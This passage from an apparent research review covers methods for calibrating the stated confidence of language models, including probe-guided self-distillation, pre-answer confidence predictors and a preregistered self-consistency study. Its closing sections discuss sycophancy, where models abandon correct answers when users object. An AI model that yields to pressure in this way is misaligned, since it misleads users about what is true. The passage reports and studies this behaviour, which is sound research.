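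More fundamentally, adding the first-turn score favors the first answer whether the model or the user is right. The test used incorrect options as the suggested answers for SciQ and alternatives written by GPT-3.5 for the other datasets, so the user rarely offered a good correction. A method that ignored the user would also have done well.

### Training a model to state a probe's score

MTCal's score is separate from what the model tells the user. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), which changes the stated number itself. Working with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, the researchers first trained a linear probe on graded trivia answers, using the activations between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer.

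Next, each model answered every training question 20 times. The probe scored each response, and a program replaced every confidence number in it with the probe's score, leaving the answer unchanged. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, rejected responses whose wording no longer matched the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of each model on 10,000 of the edited responses. The fine-tuned models state their confidence in ordinary text without the probe.

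The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence before and after. "Rescaled" is a correction fitted to trivia answers, and the last column shows a variant that gives every response to a question the average probe score of all responses to that question.

| Model and questions | Original | Rescaled | Probe-SD | Question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
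| Qwen3-14B, three other sets | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| Ministral 3 8B, three other sets | 0.634 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.089 |

Rescaling worked as well as Probe-SD on trivia, but much worse on the question sets not used in training. On those sets, Probe-SD also improved the ranking, raising Qwen's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783. The better calibration came from the new confidence values. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on its own responses without changing the confidence, ECE on those sets stayed at 0.522.

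The model also learns the probe's mistakes. In one training example, Qwen wrongly answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated a confidence of 85%. The probe lowered this to 66%, which is better but still teaches the model to be fairly sure of a wrong answer. The model also learns the probe's failure to detect consistent mistakes. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whatever the order of the options, the probe's average confidence was 0.67.

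All of these tests used single questions with no user pressure. A model trained this way still writes its confidence as text, so an insult or a demand for certainty could shift the number, as in any other model. Using the probe to create training data from hostile prompts would be risky, because any error that the hostility caused in the probe would become a training target. A safer approach, which nobody appears to have tried, would be to take the target from the neutral version of a question and use it for the hostile version too, whenever the answer is the same.

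### Predicting confidence before the answer

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also uses a probe as a teacher, but does so to improve the confidence estimate a model makes before it answers. Models usually judge an answer better once they have written it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.19 before the solution to 0.11 after it, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

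In five open-weight models, the researcher trained a probe on activations after the solution to predict whether the answer was right, then trained a second, simpler predictor to reproduce the probe's score from activations before the solution. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) in a comparison that used 600 training examples per subject.

| Subject | Ordinary probe, before answer | Distilled predictor, before answer | Probe after answer |
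|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.104 |
| Logic | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.153 |
| Mathematics | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.224 |

The distilled predictor closed about half to two-thirds of the gap without generating an answer. It is calculated separately, so it didn't change the models' stated confidence.

A later objection can't affect a confidence estimate made before the model answers. But the estimate refers to the answer the model was about to give, so it is no guide to a different answer adopted after an argument. An insult in the original question could also affect the estimate, because it would already be part of the activations. The paper includes no hostile prompts, and predictors trained on one subject, such as trivia, gave no consistent improvement on another, such as mathematics. There is therefore little reason to assume that they would transfer from calm prompts to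 abusive ones.

### A preregistered failure and a partial rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) took confidence targets from repeated answers instead of a probe. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gave nearly all its answers maximum confidence, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target for each question rose in steps from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including the result that would end the project.

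Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, 963 of which had a target confidence of 95%. With so few examples of low confidence, Gemma learned to give high confidence on everything. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The outcome under the registered rule was "stop".

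Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Cacioli had not preregistered this version, which used one model and one random seed. Accuracy fell about 7.5 points from its level before training, as much as it had with the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main cause of the drop.

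The rescued model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Cacioli didn't compute ECE, but these figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, even though average confidence and average accuracy were both close to 50%.

Cacioli presents the method as compressing "self-consistency" into a single answer, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal. But that signal is based on how many of the answers are correct, so computing it requires an answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5%.

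Nobody tested this model under pressure either. It used only two confidence values, so an insult that moved it from one to the other would change its stated confidence by 90 points. A follow-up by Cacioli, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), returned to using probe scores as targets, which vary continuously. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence then separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe did, and a further statistical correction reduced ECE to 0.042. The tests used trivia, mathematics and science questions and included no hostile users.

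### Why yielding less is not calibration

Training a model to keep its answers when users object can make it look better calibrated without improving its confidence estimates. For example, a model might always state 90% confidence and get 80 of 100 questions right. When users object to every answer, it abandons 30 right answers and corrects 10 wrong ones, which leaves 60 right and makes it overconfident by 30 percentage points. After training, it still states 90% confidence but never changes an answer, so 80 stay right and overconfidence falls to 10 points.

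If users instead object only when the model is wrong, the original model corrects 10 of those 20 answers and is overconfident by 40 percentage points across all 20, while the stubborn model corrects none and is overconfident by 90.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* shows that training models to resist wrong suggestions can also make them less likely to correct their own mistakes. The researchers trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user civilly suggested a wrong one, then tested whether the models still corrected mistakes when given evidence. In three of the models, the training reduced unjustified changes on all four question sets, but it also reduced justified changes in 9 of those 12 cases. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking task, where unjustified changes fell by 33 points and justified ones by about 50. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B,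 which had resisted well before training, the training made unjustified changes more common.

Training on both goals together helped but didn't remove the conflict. The researchers found that many of the same network components drive both kinds of change, which may be why it is hard to suppress one and keep the other. They didn't measure confidence, so a model could pass both tests and still be badly calibrated. A test of calibration under abuse would need hostile users who are sometimes right and a confidence score for the model's final answer.
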